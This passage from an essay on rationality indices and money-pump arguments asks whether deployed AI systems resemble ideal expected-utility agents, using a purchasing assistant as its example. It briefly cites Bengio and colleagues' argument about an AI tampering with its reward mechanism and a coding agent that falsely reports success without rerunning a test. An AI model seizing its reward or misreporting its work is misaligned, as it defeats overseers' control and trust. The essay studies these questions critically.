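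For a language model, the operator partly controls β. Models sample each token from their own softmax distribution, which a setting called temperature makes sharper or flatter. If the assistant names its chosen offer with a single token, halving the temperature doubles β without changing the ranking of the offers. It would be odd to say that this change made the assistant twice as rational.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, separate consistency from sharpness. They set a threshold λ between 0 and 1 and keep every option on a menu whose probability is at least λ times the highest. If an assistant chooses among three offers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a threshold of 0.5 gives a cutoff of 30 per cent and keeps the first two. An agent passes at a given threshold if a single preference ranking, possibly incomplete, accounts for the options kept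 on every menu. The kept options must be exactly those that have no other option on the menu ranked above them. One agent is at least as rational as another if it passes at every threshold at which the other passes.

Every softmax agent passes at every threshold, because the options it keeps are always those whose utility is within a fixed distance of the best option's. By this standard, it is maximally rational whatever its β. The assistant with the 95 per cent cycle fails at any threshold above about 0.053, so the check detects the fault that the fitted β does not show.

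The check sometimes contradicts the swaps index. Ok and Tserenjigmid allow for indifference, so they count an assistant that chooses at random between two equally good offers as maximally rational. The basic swaps index assumes a strict ranking, so the same assistant gets 0.5, the worst possible score for a menu of two. Apesteguia and Ballester describe an extension that allows ties, but an analyst must still decide whether a random choice reflects indifference or a mistake.

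Ok and Tserenjigmid's ordering also leaves many pairs unranked. It can't compare two agents that usually choose the best option but slip at random, if their slip rates differ. For such pairs they supply an index, which improves as slips become rarer when the slip rate is low. Once slips are frequent enough, the index improves as they become more frequent, because the agent starts to resemble one that is indifferent between all the options. They concede that their method is useless for comparing agents that don't choose at random. At a temperature of zero, the method could show only whether an assistant's choices are rational.

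### Whether an index can be right for a purpose

Defenders of indices can say that each index suits certain purposes, without claiming that any one of them measures rationality as such. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) seems to take this approach. It explains how the sum a trader could extract from a consumer can usefully indicate how far that consumer falls short of maximising utility. Echenique, too, recommends reporting several indices together with their advantages and drawbacks.

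The reply works well for agents A and B. A manager who wants to know how much a trader could extract in one round through all five markets should use the monetary loss, which is 18 for A and 5.4 for B. A manager who wants to fit a utility function to past orders, and to know how many orders to discard first, should use the Houtman-Maks index, which is one for A and three for B. The two rankings no longer conflict once the purpose is clear, because they measure different things.

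*Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues, however, that the extent to which someone can make a Dutch book against an agent is not a good measure of how well its probabilities guide it to valuable actions. The two suppliers from the discussion of wrong beliefs illustrate this. One charges €40 and is on time in 60 per cent of cases, the other charges €45 and is on time in 90 per cent, and on-time delivery is worth €30. An assistant that gives the more expensive supplier a 70 per cent chance of being on time and a 30 per cent chance of being late is coherent, but it orders from the cheaper one, which costs the office €4 more on average once delays are counted. A second assistant gives the more expensive supplier a 90 per cent chance of being on time and a 20 per cent chance of being late. These probabilities add up to 110 per cent, so someone could make a Dutch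 book against it, but it orders from the right supplier if it decides by the chance of on-time delivery.

The swaps index is also meant to recover an agent's true ranking from imperfect choices, and it can fail to do so. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that it succeeds whenever the agent chooses the better of any two options more often than the worse, across all the menus that contain both. Softmax agents meet this condition, as do agents that usually take the best option and otherwise choose at random. An assistant that favours the first offer in a list may not meet it. If a supplier pays to have its inferior offer always listed first, and the assistant takes the first offer 80 per cent of the time, the assistant will appear from the swaps index to prefer the inferior offer, with an inconsistency of only 0.2. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge a similar failure for agents that overlook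 some options, and suggest a modified index for them.

A transfer argument is meant to support a particular conclusion X, so an index helps if a good score makes X more likely. When X is "a trader can't take more than €6 in one round of these purchases", the money pump calculation provides almost all the evidence needed. When X is "the system will tamper with the mechanism that issues its reward", as in Bengio and colleagues' argument, nothing in the definition of any of these indices connects a good score with X. Someone would have to establish the connection with a theorem or with experiments on systems that have different scores. "Close to ideal" can therefore have a clear meaning, contrary to what the sceptic says, but each clear meaning supports only some conclusions.

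### From shoppers to deployed systems

The inventors of these indices applied them to households, experimental subjects and statistical procedures. Researchers have since computed some of them for language models, but computing a score doesn't show that it is valid, and it isn't always clear how to compute one. Afriat's index shrinks a budget, and *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) finds that its definition becomes ambiguous when the money left over is itself one of the things the agent chooses. The purchasing assistant raises a similar problem because it has no fixed budget and aims to keep costs down. An analyst could shrink the price of each offer, or the price together with a money value for fast delivery, and might get a different score each way.

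A score also depends on the choices the tester offers. Echenique describes a shopper who buys three goods and switches between two fixed sets of preferences. With prices of (1, 1, 0.1) followed by (1, 0.1, 1), the shopper scores about 0.2 on Afriat's index. With (1, 1, 0.1) followed by (0.1, 1, 1), the same switch produces no violation, so the score is 1. He adds that simulated random choices, which researchers often use to check whether a test can detect violations, wouldn't distinguish between the two sets of prices. An assistant could therefore score high in a laboratory because the test prices didn't reveal its inconsistent preferences, then place contradictory orders when an office's suppliers change their prices.

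To validate an index of rationality, the office would need to test a prediction that could fail. It could choose an index, calculate it for several assistants on one set of offers, and check whether the assistants with better scores overspend less on a different set from other suppliers. It should also compare the index with a simpler measure, such as how often each assistant takes the more expensive of two offers that arrive on the same day. If the simpler measure predicts overspending just as well, the office doesn't need to measure how rational its assistant is.

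## Similarity relations that need no single scale of rationality

"Close to ideal" requires a scale only if closeness has to be one quantity. A transfer argument asks for less than that, namely some likeness R that preserves its conclusion X. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, points out that "approximating an ideal" can mean several things: bringing certain quantities near their ideal values, getting nearly as much value as the ideal would yield, having as many of the ideal's features as possible, or preserving the relationships that hold in the ideal case. An agent can do well in one of these ways and badly in another. For AI systems, there are five candidates for R:

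1. Axiom matching: the assistant satisfies a stated list of the axioms.
2. Choice agreement: in at least a stated share of a stated class of decisions, the assistant chooses as the ideal buyer does.
3. Near-optimality: the assistant's expected loss against the best available option is at most ε.
4. Internal likeness: the assistant contains parts that work as beliefs, goals and a search for good actions.
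5. Shared premises: the assistant has just those properties of the ideal buyer that the derivation of X uses.

### Matching axiom by axiom

An analyst who matches axioms reports a list instead of a score. If hundreds of trials reveal no cycles in the assistant's preferences but several choices of the kind Allais described, the list marks transitivity "no violation found" and independence "violated". The second entry is more certain because one violation refutes an axiom, whereas no finite number of trials can prove one, since each axiom covers every lottery.

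Some conclusions require only part of the list. If an assistant's preferences over twenty offers are complete and transitive, it ranks some offer at least as high as every other. This holds even if its preferences violate both independence and continuity, although the assistant may then fail to weigh a late delivery in proportion to its probability, as expected utility requires.

It would be a mistake to judge how close a system is to the ideal by counting the axioms it satisfies. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, quotes the political theorist Robert Goodin's example of a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls. A new silver Ford has two of those three features and a one-year-old black Mercedes has none, but the buyer may still prefer the Mercedes. Similarly, two assistants can each satisfy three of the four axioms and still differ in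 an important way. One that violates only independence has a best offer on every list, while one that violates only transitivity may have no best offer on some lists.

### Comparison by agreement

Some agents can be compared without counting the axioms they satisfy. If one agent satisfies every axiom that another satisfies, and one more, it matches the ideal in strictly more respects. The same idea works for inconsistency indices. One agent is nearer the ideal than another if it scores no worse on any admissible index and better on at least one.

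Agent A made one large mistake and agent B made three small ones, and they ranked in a different order depending on the index. Agent D faces the same five markets and makes just one of B's small mistakes.

| Agent | Afriat's index | Houtman-Maks index | Total a trader could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 9/10 | 18 |
| B | 0.97 | 7/10 | 5.4 |
| D | 0.97 | 9/10 | 1.8 |

D does better than A on Afriat's index and equally well on the Houtman-Maks index. It does as well as B on Afriat's index and better on the Houtman-Maks index. D is therefore closer to the ideal than both, but A and B cannot be ranked against each other. Adding the trader's takings as a third index does not change this ordering.

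Mathematicians call such a relation a partial order. It is transitive, so if D is nearer the ideal than A, and A is nearer than a third agent, then D is nearer than that agent too. An engineer whose update raises one score and lowers none can say that the update brought the assistant nearer the ideal. The office can also use the relation to extend a conclusion from one agent to another. Suppose it has found that A's overspending is tolerable, and has reason to believe that a better score on any of these indices never makes overspending worse. It can then conclude that D's overspending is tolerable too, without working out how much nearer D is to the ideal.

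A partial order doesn't support statements about amounts, such as "D has halved the distance". It also doesn't make A and B equal. If they were equal, any improvement to A would put it ahead of B, but raising A's score on Afriat's index from 0.70 to 0.75 leaves the two without a ranking. "Close enough" can still be defined as meeting a list of minimum scores. If the minimums are 0.95 on Afriat's index and 9/10 on the Houtman-Maks index, D passes and A and B each fail one. The office would need a separate reason for each minimum.

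The result also depends on which indices are admissible. A would score higher than D on an index based only on the market where D makes its mistake, so admitting that index would leave the two unranked. Longer lists of indices tend to leave fewer pairs ranked. If scores on k indices were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two agents does better on all of them would be 2/2ᵏ, which is 1/2 for two indices and 1/16 for five. Real indices overlap in what they measure, so rankings should be more common than that. A sensible rule is to admit an index only if the office has a use for the quantity it measures.

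Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose a profile of five capacities for agents that run on language models. Each capacity gets a score from 0 to 1. Applied to the purchasing assistant, they are roughly these:

- Context sensitivity: its choice changes when a relevant detail changes, and only then.
- Temporal continuity: it keeps track of earlier orders and notices contradictions.
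- Multimodal coordination: it combines what different tools return, such as a price list and a delivery calendar.
- Adaptive interaction: it changes its approach after an order fails.
- Metacognitive monitoring: it estimates what it doesn't know and acts on that estimate.

To measure context sensitivity, the evaluator runs a task, changes one thing, and runs it again. This takes two rates, one for how often the system stays stable under irrelevant changes and one for how often it responds to relevant ones. An assistant that used the same supplier whatever the list contained would score perfectly on stability and zero on response.

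Upreti and colleagues keep the five scores separate because a total would hide where a system fails. Their example is a coding agent that corrects a comparison in a file, then restores the original mistake when it edits the file again in response to a different test failure. It reports success without rerunning the test. An evaluator who judged each step alone might accept all of them, and one who looked only at the outcome would see that the agent failed but not why. The profile traces the failure to the agent's memory, planning and control of its own steps. However, the profiles in the paper are illustrative estimates, and its central hypothesis, that differences between profiles predict different failures in deployment, has not yet been tested on an empirical benchmark.

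Higher scores don't mean a system is closer to the ideal agent, since none of the five measures violations of the axioms. A low score can also be appropriate for a system's task, as Upreti and colleagues say of a program that summarises a text in one step and has little use for memory. Their profile for a whole system scores memory and planning separately, but it averages each score over tasks, so a failure that occurs in one task out of a thousand can have almost no effect on it.

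### When repairing one fault makes the whole worse

In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if a constraint rules out one of the conditions for an optimal economy, such as prices equal to marginal cost, the other conditions are in general no longer desirable, even when they remain attainable. This result, known as the general theory of second best, contradicted what The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) describes as the conventional wisdom, that governments should fulfil these conditions wherever they could, even if the conditions failed elsewhere. An engineer who learns that D is nearer the ideal than B might make a similar assumption and remove B's mistakes one at a time, expecting each repair to help.

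The assistant that overestimated delivery times and misread its deadline showed that repairing one fault can do harm. Sometimes it is also unclear what counts as a fault. Suppose an office needs 100 filters a month. The assistant forecasts a need for 125 but, to avoid overfilling the storeroom, orders only 80 per cent of its forecast, or 100. If an engineer corrects only the forecast, the assistant orders 80 and the office runs out. The right share to order is 100 divided by the forecast, so whether 80 per cent is a fault depends on the forecast. If the assistant had instead ordered too many filters and too little paper, correcting either mistake would have helped.

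Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem gives conditions under which even preserving the ideal's ratios is a mistake, which is less obvious than the point that errors can cancel out. Preserving ratios looks safer than copying the ideal's features. Daoust notes that if nobody comes to a party planned for a hundred guests, it would be silly to bake for a hundred, but it still makes sense to keep to one piece of cake per guest.

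Daoust illustrates this with a welfare function ab + bc + ca, where a, b and c are amounts of apples, bananas and cherries, and a constraint limits the available combinations. Welfare is highest, at about 1.218, with 0.577 apples and 0.668 each of bananas and cherries. A second constraint then rules out the ideal rate of exchange between apples and cherries. The best remaining combination has 0.328 apples, 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries, and yields 1.108. It has about 1.5 times as many cherries as bananas, so even the ideal balance between those two, which was equal amounts, is no longer best.

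The same thing can happen to an agent's beliefs. Daoust adapts Staffel's idea of measuring how far an agent's probabilities are from those that rationality requires. The measure in this example adds together penalties for incoherence and for departing from a known chance. In the ideal case, the agent gives a proposition a probability of 0.648 and its negation 0.352. When an extra constraint blocks one of the ideal trade-offs, the best available probabilities are 0.701 and 0.235, which are incoherent because they add up to only 0.936. Daoust chose the constraints to produce the example, however, and leaves readers to imagine why someone would face them. The example shows that such cases are possible, but not how common they are.

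The theorem of the second best is narrower than people often assume. Schwarz stresses in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that it concerns ratios between quantities that trade off against one another, and that it applies only when these quantities are non-separable, meaning that total value isn't just a sum of separate contributions. Wiens also denies that the theorem applies whenever something prevents an ideal from being reached. Schwarz finds it plausible that, if each feature contributes separately and more of it is always better, the best attainable state is also the closest to the ideal.

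Some evidence about incoherent probabilities is also encouraging. Staffel (2018) argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better guides to action. One of her results is that, for any incoherent probabilities, some move towards coherence is guaranteed both to make them more accurate and to reduce the agent's exposure to a Dutch book. Konek discusses this result in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*.

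An engineer who makes an assistant's probabilities coherent is not guaranteed to make them more accurate, because only some coherent probabilities are more accurate whatever happens. If inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors, the assistant that gave both on-time and late delivery a probability of 0.6 has an inaccuracy of 0.52 in either case. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) reduces this to 0.50 in both cases. Moving to (0.6, 0.4) also makes the probabilities coherent, but it reduces inaccuracy to 0.32 if the part is on time and raises it to 0.72 if the part is late.

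Besharov (2004), in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, models a person who chooses how much effort to put into a project while overestimating what effort achieves, giving too little weight to the future, and feeling regret. Because all three biases affect the same choice, Besharov finds that some combinations can produce exactly the right amount of effort. An observer who detects the biases but doesn't know the right choice can't tell that the person has made it. Even correcting every known bias has unclear effects if others remain undiscovered. For the office, this is a reason to retest the whole assistant after each repair by looking at what it buys.

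### Agreement over a stated class of decisions

Choice agreement compares orders and ignores faults. The analyst might define the class as pairs of offers that arrive on the same day, differ in price by at least one euro, and use the search tool's usual wording. If the assistant takes the cheaper offer in all of 299 pairs drawn at random from this class, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that it disagrees with the ideal buyer on less than 1 per cent of such pairs. An assistant that disagreed on 1 per cent of them would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of taking the cheaper offer every time.

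This evidence requires no judgement about which faults are worse, but it applies only to pairs drawn in the same way. Agreement also means little in a small class if the analyst looks for any ideal buyer that matches instead of fixing the ideal buyer's utilities beforehand. With three offers there are three pairs, and the assistant can choose in 2³ = 8 ways. Six of these fit some strict ranking, so an assistant that tosses a coin for each pair has a 75 per cent chance of agreeing perfectly with some ideal buyer. The chance falls to 24/64, or 37.5 per cent, for four offers and to 120/1,024, or about 12 per cent, for five.

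Even perfect agreement may not show which ideal buyer the assistant resembles. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. An assistant that always pays extra for a courier may care about speed, or it may care about cost and believe that ordinary post loses one parcel in three. If the manager told it that the post had become reliable, an assistant that cared about cost would switch to the post, while one that cared about speed would keep using the courier. Agreement in past orders therefore can't establish X if X concerns what happens after such news.

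### How much near-optimality constrains behaviour

Choice agreement counts all disagreements equally, whereas near-optimality weights each one by how much the assistant loses from it. An assistant that loses almost nothing may therefore still choose differently from the ideal buyer, and a short calculation shows how far their choices can differ.

Let g be the gap in utility between the best option and the next best, and let p be the probability that the assistant takes anything other than the best. Whenever it does so, it loses at least g, and when it takes the best it loses nothing. Its expected loss is therefore at least p·g. If the expected loss is at most ε, then p·g ≤ ε, which gives

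p ≤ ε/g.

With ε = 0.02 and a gap of 0.5, the assistant takes a worse option at most 4 per cent of the time. The discount offer and the certain €50 order from the spare-part example have utilities of 0.80 and 0.75, a gap of 0.05, which raises the limit to 40 per cent. With a gap of 0.01, the formula gives 2, which is no constraint because no probability exceeds 1. The assistant could then take the worse offer every time, losing 0.01 in utility on each order, and still count as near-optimal even though it never chooses what the ideal agent would.

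The bound ε/g can't be tightened without further information. If the second-best option is worse than the best by exactly g, with g larger than ε, and the assistant takes it with probability ε/g and the best option otherwise, its expected loss is exactly ε. Unlike β in the softmax model, the bound doesn't depend on the unit of utility, because doubling every utility doubles both ε and g.

Closeness in conduct doesn't guarantee closeness in value either. An assistant could agree with the ideal buyer on 99 orders out of 100 and, on the other, commit the office to a machine it can't use. If that order loses 100 on the same scale, the expected loss per order is 1, fifty times the ε above. The option nearest the best one can also be a bad choice. If the ideal delivery slot, two o'clock, is full, the nearest alternative might be one o'clock, when the office is closed for lunch. The assistant should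 then take the slot at ten.

It also matters what the expectation covers. The bound as derived applies to a single decision in which the expected loss is at most ε, but offices usually measure an average over many decisions. If one kind of decision makes up a share s of the total, the assistant could lose nothing on the rest and have all its losses there, so the bound weakens to

p ≤ ε/(s·g).

For a kind of decision that accounts for one order in a hundred, with ε = 0.02 and g = 0.5, this gives 4, which again is no constraint. A good average over routine orders is therefore compatible with any behaviour in a rare one, even when the stakes are high enough to make the ideal buyer's choice obvious.

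Near-optimality best supports a transfer argument when the ideal agent does X because X is much better than the alternatives, and when there is reason, from measurement or otherwise, to think the real system's loss on that decision is small. If X is only slightly better, near-optimality gives no reason to expect the real system to do X.

### Beliefs, goals and search inside the system

Tests of orders and losses cover only the conditions in which they were run. If the assistant worked internally like an ideal buyer, with beliefs about suppliers, a goal, and a search for the action that serves it, we would have a reason to expect it to act like one in new conditions too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict behavior without first finding such internal workings.

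Dennett called his method the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those goals according to those beliefs. The observer begins by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes the assumption where predictions fail. Dennett calls any object an intentional system whenever someone can successfully adopt this stance towards it, in a definition that Stich (2011) quotes in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*.

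*Grokking the Intentional Stance* places Dennett's view between realism and interpretationism. Realists think a detailed enough science of the brain could find a person's beliefs inside the head, while interpretationists think that whether someone has a belief is a matter of interpretation, like whether someone has style. Dennett held that belief is objective, but that an observer can discern it only by using the predictive strategy and confirm it only by that strategy's success. His reason, in a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*, is that human affairs contain patterns that persist through much physical variation, and that people describe these patterns in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

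The purchasing assistant could contain such a pattern. An engineer might run it on different hardware, rename the suppliers, and resample the model's wording each time. If the assistant still ordered the cheapest part that would arrive by Friday, one could predict every order from a description of its goal. Someone who calculated each activation in the neural network could also predict the orders but might never notice what they had in common. Levine finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents and remarks that when one books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

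Critics worry that the stance succeeds too easily. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder, and correctly predict that it will turn on the heating. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter requirement, that attributing beliefs and desires must unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat fails this requirement because describing one switch is enough to explain everything it does. In a test Levine describes, someone wires the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, and it responds to a cold room by cooling it further. An agent that wanted a warm room and had noticed the new wiring would stop.

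By this standard, we can describe an assistant in terms of goals if the same goal explains why it changes courier during a strike, splits an order when stock is low, and waits when the manager postpones a deadline. If it takes the first offer on every list, the rule "takes the first offer" predicts its behavior just as well, and the goal adds nothing. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) defends a more relaxed use of such concepts, arguing that they have meaning only within approximate theories and that it is unfair to reject them for lacking a definition that covers every conceivable state of the world. That seems reasonable, but it also limits a transfer argument, because relying on an approximate theory is justified only in the range where it has predicted well.

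The case for internal likeness is strongest outside that range. Two assistants might give the same answers in every test, even though one compares price and delivery time for each offer and the other has memorised good answers to similar lists. When a supplier starts quoting prices in dollars, the first may still choose well and the second may not. Dennett's defenders can reply that this is a difference in behaviour, so the stance was never fully successful for the assistant with the memorised answers. They are right, but the office would want to know about the difference before placing an order, and examining the assistants' inner workings might reveal it by then.

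Behaviour can sometimes reveal much about an agent's beliefs. Levine presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that uses regret, the difference in utility between an agent's policy and the best one. The agent faces a family of changes to its environment and knows each time which change has occurred. If its regret is small under every change, its choices determine an approximately correct causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility.

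The method is to find the point at which the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose two suppliers charge the same. One sends parts by rail and is on time 70 per cent of the time. The other sends them by road and is on time 90 per cent of the time when the motorway is open and 10 per cent when it is closed. If c is the probability of a closure, the road supplier is better as long as 0.9 − 0.8c is more than 0.7, so the ideal buyer switches to rail at c = 25 per cent. An assistant that switches at 50 per cent is choosing as though the road supplier were on time 50 per cent of the time when the motorway is closed, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. At closure probabilities just below 50 per cent, its regret is almost 0.2. If an assistant's regret never exceeds 0.02, its switching point must lie between 22.5 and 27.5 per cent, which corresponds to estimating that the road supplier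 is on time between about 1 and 17 per cent of the time when the motorway is closed.

An agent with low regret in a wide range of conditions therefore has something like accurate beliefs. But the theorem assumes that the analyst knows the agent's utilities and that the agent's decision doesn't change the environmental variables that affect those utilities. Levine also points out that the theorem doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

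Another problem with claiming internal likeness is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the ideal buyer no inner workings to resemble, so anyone making the claim has to add a design. Levine describes two designs. One has a utility function and maximises its expected value. The other, from theoretical neuroscience, has as its goal a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. It prefers plans with low scores, and it calculates a plan's score as how surprising the results would be under that distribution, minus the information it expects to gain.

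The two designs can disagree about a single order. Suppose the desired distribution gives on-time delivery a probability of 0.9 and late delivery 0.1. Their surprises, the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, are 0.105 and 2.303. A familiar supplier is known to be on time in 90 per cent of cases, so its expected surprise is 0.325 and an order would teach the agent nothing. A new supplier is either always on time or always late, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Its expected surprise is 0.545, but one delivery would show which kind of supplier it is. The second design subtracts 0.500 for this information, which leaves a score of about 0.04, so it orders from the new supplier. An agent that maximises expected utility, with the utility of each result set to minus its surprise, stays with the familiar supplier if it will never order again. Both designs have beliefs, a goal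 and a way of choosing plans, so finding these in the assistant would not by itself show which supplier it will choose.

### Sharing the premises of the derivation

A proof about an ideal buyer may use only a few of the buyer's properties. For example, an ideal buyer without ties never switches from one old offer to another when a new offer is added to the list. Such a buyer has a single ranking and takes the highest-ranked offer on any list, so if it chose a before the addition, it must now choose either a or the new offer. This proof uses the single ranking and the rule of taking the top offer, but not probabilities, continuity or independence. An assistant that handles risk badly may still satisfy both premises, and the result then holds for it exactly.

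This relation avoids the measurement problem because it doesn't require comparing faults with one another. A fault either affects a premise of the proof or is irrelevant to X. The relation also explains why the kind of similarity that matters depends on the conclusion, since proofs of different conclusions use different properties.

The shared properties may be X in other words. Suppose the analyst establishes the two premises by recording one choice from every possible list. If adding an offer never causes a switch between old offers, the choices must fit a single ranking. The analyst can find this ranking by taking the assistant's choice from the full list, removing that offer, and repeating with what remains until the list is empty. The premises and X are therefore equivalent, so the transfer argument adds nothing to the records that support the premises.

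An argument can be informative even if its premises are equivalent to its conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are equivalent to the claim they imply, but the theorem is still informative because people can assess the axioms without knowing an agent's utilities. An argument from likeness to X is trivial unless some of the evidence for the likeness comes from something other than a direct check of X. With twenty offers, for example, the analyst can test all 190 pairs. If the choices fit one ranking, and the assistant's code shows that it goes through a list comparing two offers at a time and keeping the better one, the analyst can conclude that its choices fit that ranking for all 1,048,555 lists of two or more offers, which are too many to test in practice.

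The relation also needs care when the assistant has a property only approximately. Suppose the same assistant keeps the better of two offers in 97 per cent of comparisons, with independent errors. If the best of twenty offers comes last, it has to win only one comparison, so the assistant orders it 97 per cent of the time. If it comes first, it has to win nineteen in a row, and the probability falls to 0.97¹⁹, or about 56 per cent. The premise that the assistant keeps the better offer is equally close to the truth in both cases, but the argument uses it once in the first case and nineteen times in the second. An analyst should therefore check how often a proof uses a premise as well as how inaccurate the premise is, because only some theorems tolerate such errors.

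X may also have several proofs with different premises. A system that lacks a property used in one proof may still satisfy all the premises of another, so this difference from the ideal agent doesn't show that X is false. The proof with the weakest premises is worth looking for, because more systems will satisfy them.

This work has to be redone for each conclusion. Showing that an assistant shares the two premises about lists does not support conclusions about its spending, its response to threats or its treatment of rewards. Bengio and colleagues' theorem about reward tampering concerns a policy with the highest long-term expected reward, and no real training process is likely to find exactly that policy. To apply shared premises there, someone would need to prove that tampering follows from properties that a trained system could have and that a laboratory could detect without waiting for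 the tampering. Those properties might include planning several steps ahead and being able to reach the mechanism that issues the system's reward, but they could not include a disposition to seize that mechanism, because that restates the conclusion.

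## Whether pressure against exploitation makes AI systems resemble the ideal

Establishing any of these similarity relations requires evidence about a particular system. A well-known argument in AI safety is meant to establish premise 2 for a whole class of systems without testing any of them. It holds that a trader can lead any agent that violates the axioms into losses for nothing in return, and that capable agents avoid such losses and therefore satisfy the axioms. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward a version in 2007 and 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. If the argument is sound, it establishes full axiom matching, even for systems that nobody has built yet.

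### A money pump with three offers

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it where it began, minus some money. Suppose the purchasing assistant follows a simple rule. If two offers arrive no more than a day apart, it takes the cheaper one, and otherwise it takes the faster one. It has three offers:

- slow: €40, arrives in four days
- middle: €44, arrives in three days
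- fast: €48, arrives in two days

The assistant prefers the slow option to the middle one and the middle option to the fast one, because in each case the preferred option is €4 cheaper and only a day later. But it prefers the fast option to the slow one, because a two-day delay is too long to ignore. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes the same kind of cycle in a coffee drinker who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one.

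Now suppose the assistant has reserved the slow offer, and a broker charges €1 for each exchange of reservations. The assistant swaps slow for fast, fast for middle, and middle for slow. Each time it prefers what it gets, even with the fee added to the price. It ends up with the slow offer again after paying €3, and after ten rounds it has paid €30. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky's article on the reference website Arbital, adapts an example from Omohundro, in which a traveller pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up back in the starting city.

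Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument from three premises about AI systems whose abilities are at least roughly comparable to those of people:

1. Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, there is a series of trades that leads an agent that violates it to a guaranteed loss.
2. Avoidance: these AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Informativeness: knowing that they will behave as if they maximised expected utility helps us predict what they will do.

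Exploitability and Avoidance together imply that the systems satisfy all four axioms, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that the systems behave as expected-utility maximisers. Informativeness isn't needed to reach that conclusion, but the conclusion would be useless without it. Bales rejects all three premises, although he thinks weaker versions are worth defending.

### Planning ahead and keeping to a plan

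An agent with good preferences can still lose money to someone who knows more than it does, so Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance which trades are coming. This knowledge is enough to defeat the broker's scheme. Suppose the assistant knows that the broker will offer the three exchanges in that order and then leave. If it reached the last exchange, it would swap middle for slow. Accepting the second exchange would therefore leave it with the slow offer and €3 in fees, while refusing would leave it with the fast offer and €1 in fees. It prefers the fast offer, so it would refuse the second exchange. It therefore accepts only the first, paying €1 to swap the slow offer for the fast one.

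Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" exploits even an agent that plans ahead. The broker first offers to go away for €1. If the assistant refuses, the broker offers to swap slow for middle at no charge, and if it refuses again, to swap slow for fast, also at no charge. The assistant would accept the fast offer at the end, so it would accept the middle offer before that, since it prefers middle to fast. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore leave it with the middle offer at €44, while paying lets it keep the slow offer at a total of €41. So it pays, though it could have kept the slow offer without paying the €1 by refusing everything. In an extended version, the agent pays more than a million dollars.

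An agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and keeping to it. The assistant could resolve to refuse all three proposals, and then refuse the fast offer when it comes, even though it prefers fast to slow. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that are still open, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. He may be right about rationality, but an engineer can program an assistant to keep to its plans whether or not this is rational. The assistant would then be safe from the broker and still have cyclic preferences.

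### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to defend with a money pump. The assistant described earlier, which has no settled preference between a clean supplier and a cheap one, may have a preferential gap rather than be indifferent. If it were indifferent, taking €1 off either price would make it prefer that supplier, but a preferential gap can remain after such a discount. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar bill comes with the egg.

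Suppose the assistant has an order with the clean supplier. The broker offers to exchange it for an order with the cheap supplier, and then to exchange that for the original order plus a €1 surcharge. The assistant has no preference against either exchange, so it may accept both and pay €1 for what it already had. But its preferences don't require it to accept. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, which removes the danger. Under this policy, the assistant won't take back the clean order with a surcharge after giving it up without one. He shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

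Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme that does force the agent to pay, if it is cautious. With the assistant's order, it would run as follows:

1. The broker offers to go away for €1.
2. If the assistant refuses, the broker offers to go away for €2.
3. If it refuses again, the broker offers to swap the clean order for the cheap one, free of charge.
4. If it refuses that too, the broker offers the cheap order with a €1 surcharge.

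The assistant might accept at step 4, because it has no preference between the clean order and the cheap one with a surcharge. It would take the free swap at step 3 to avoid that risk. At step 2 it would therefore be choosing between paying €2 for the clean order and getting the cheap one, and it might do either. It pays €1 at step 1 to avoid the risk of paying €2.

Thornley's policy also blocks this scheme. An assistant that has refused to pay €1 will not then pay €2, so it has no reason to pay anything at the start. Gustafsson would object that the policy makes a choice depend on offers that are no longer open, contrary to Decision-Tree Separability. But whether a system can follow the policy matters more for predicting what it will do, and following it requires a record of refused offers. An assistant that can't look up last month's orders could still lose money to a broker who waits a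 month between proposals.

If Thornley is right, an agent can violate completeness and still avoid sure losses, so the exploitation argument supports a resemblance between AI systems and the ideal agent on fewer axioms. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. But the argument against cycles of strict preference does not, so it still supports a limited form of transitivity. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model a system's behaviour, but he leaves the question open.

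### The dispute over coherence theorems

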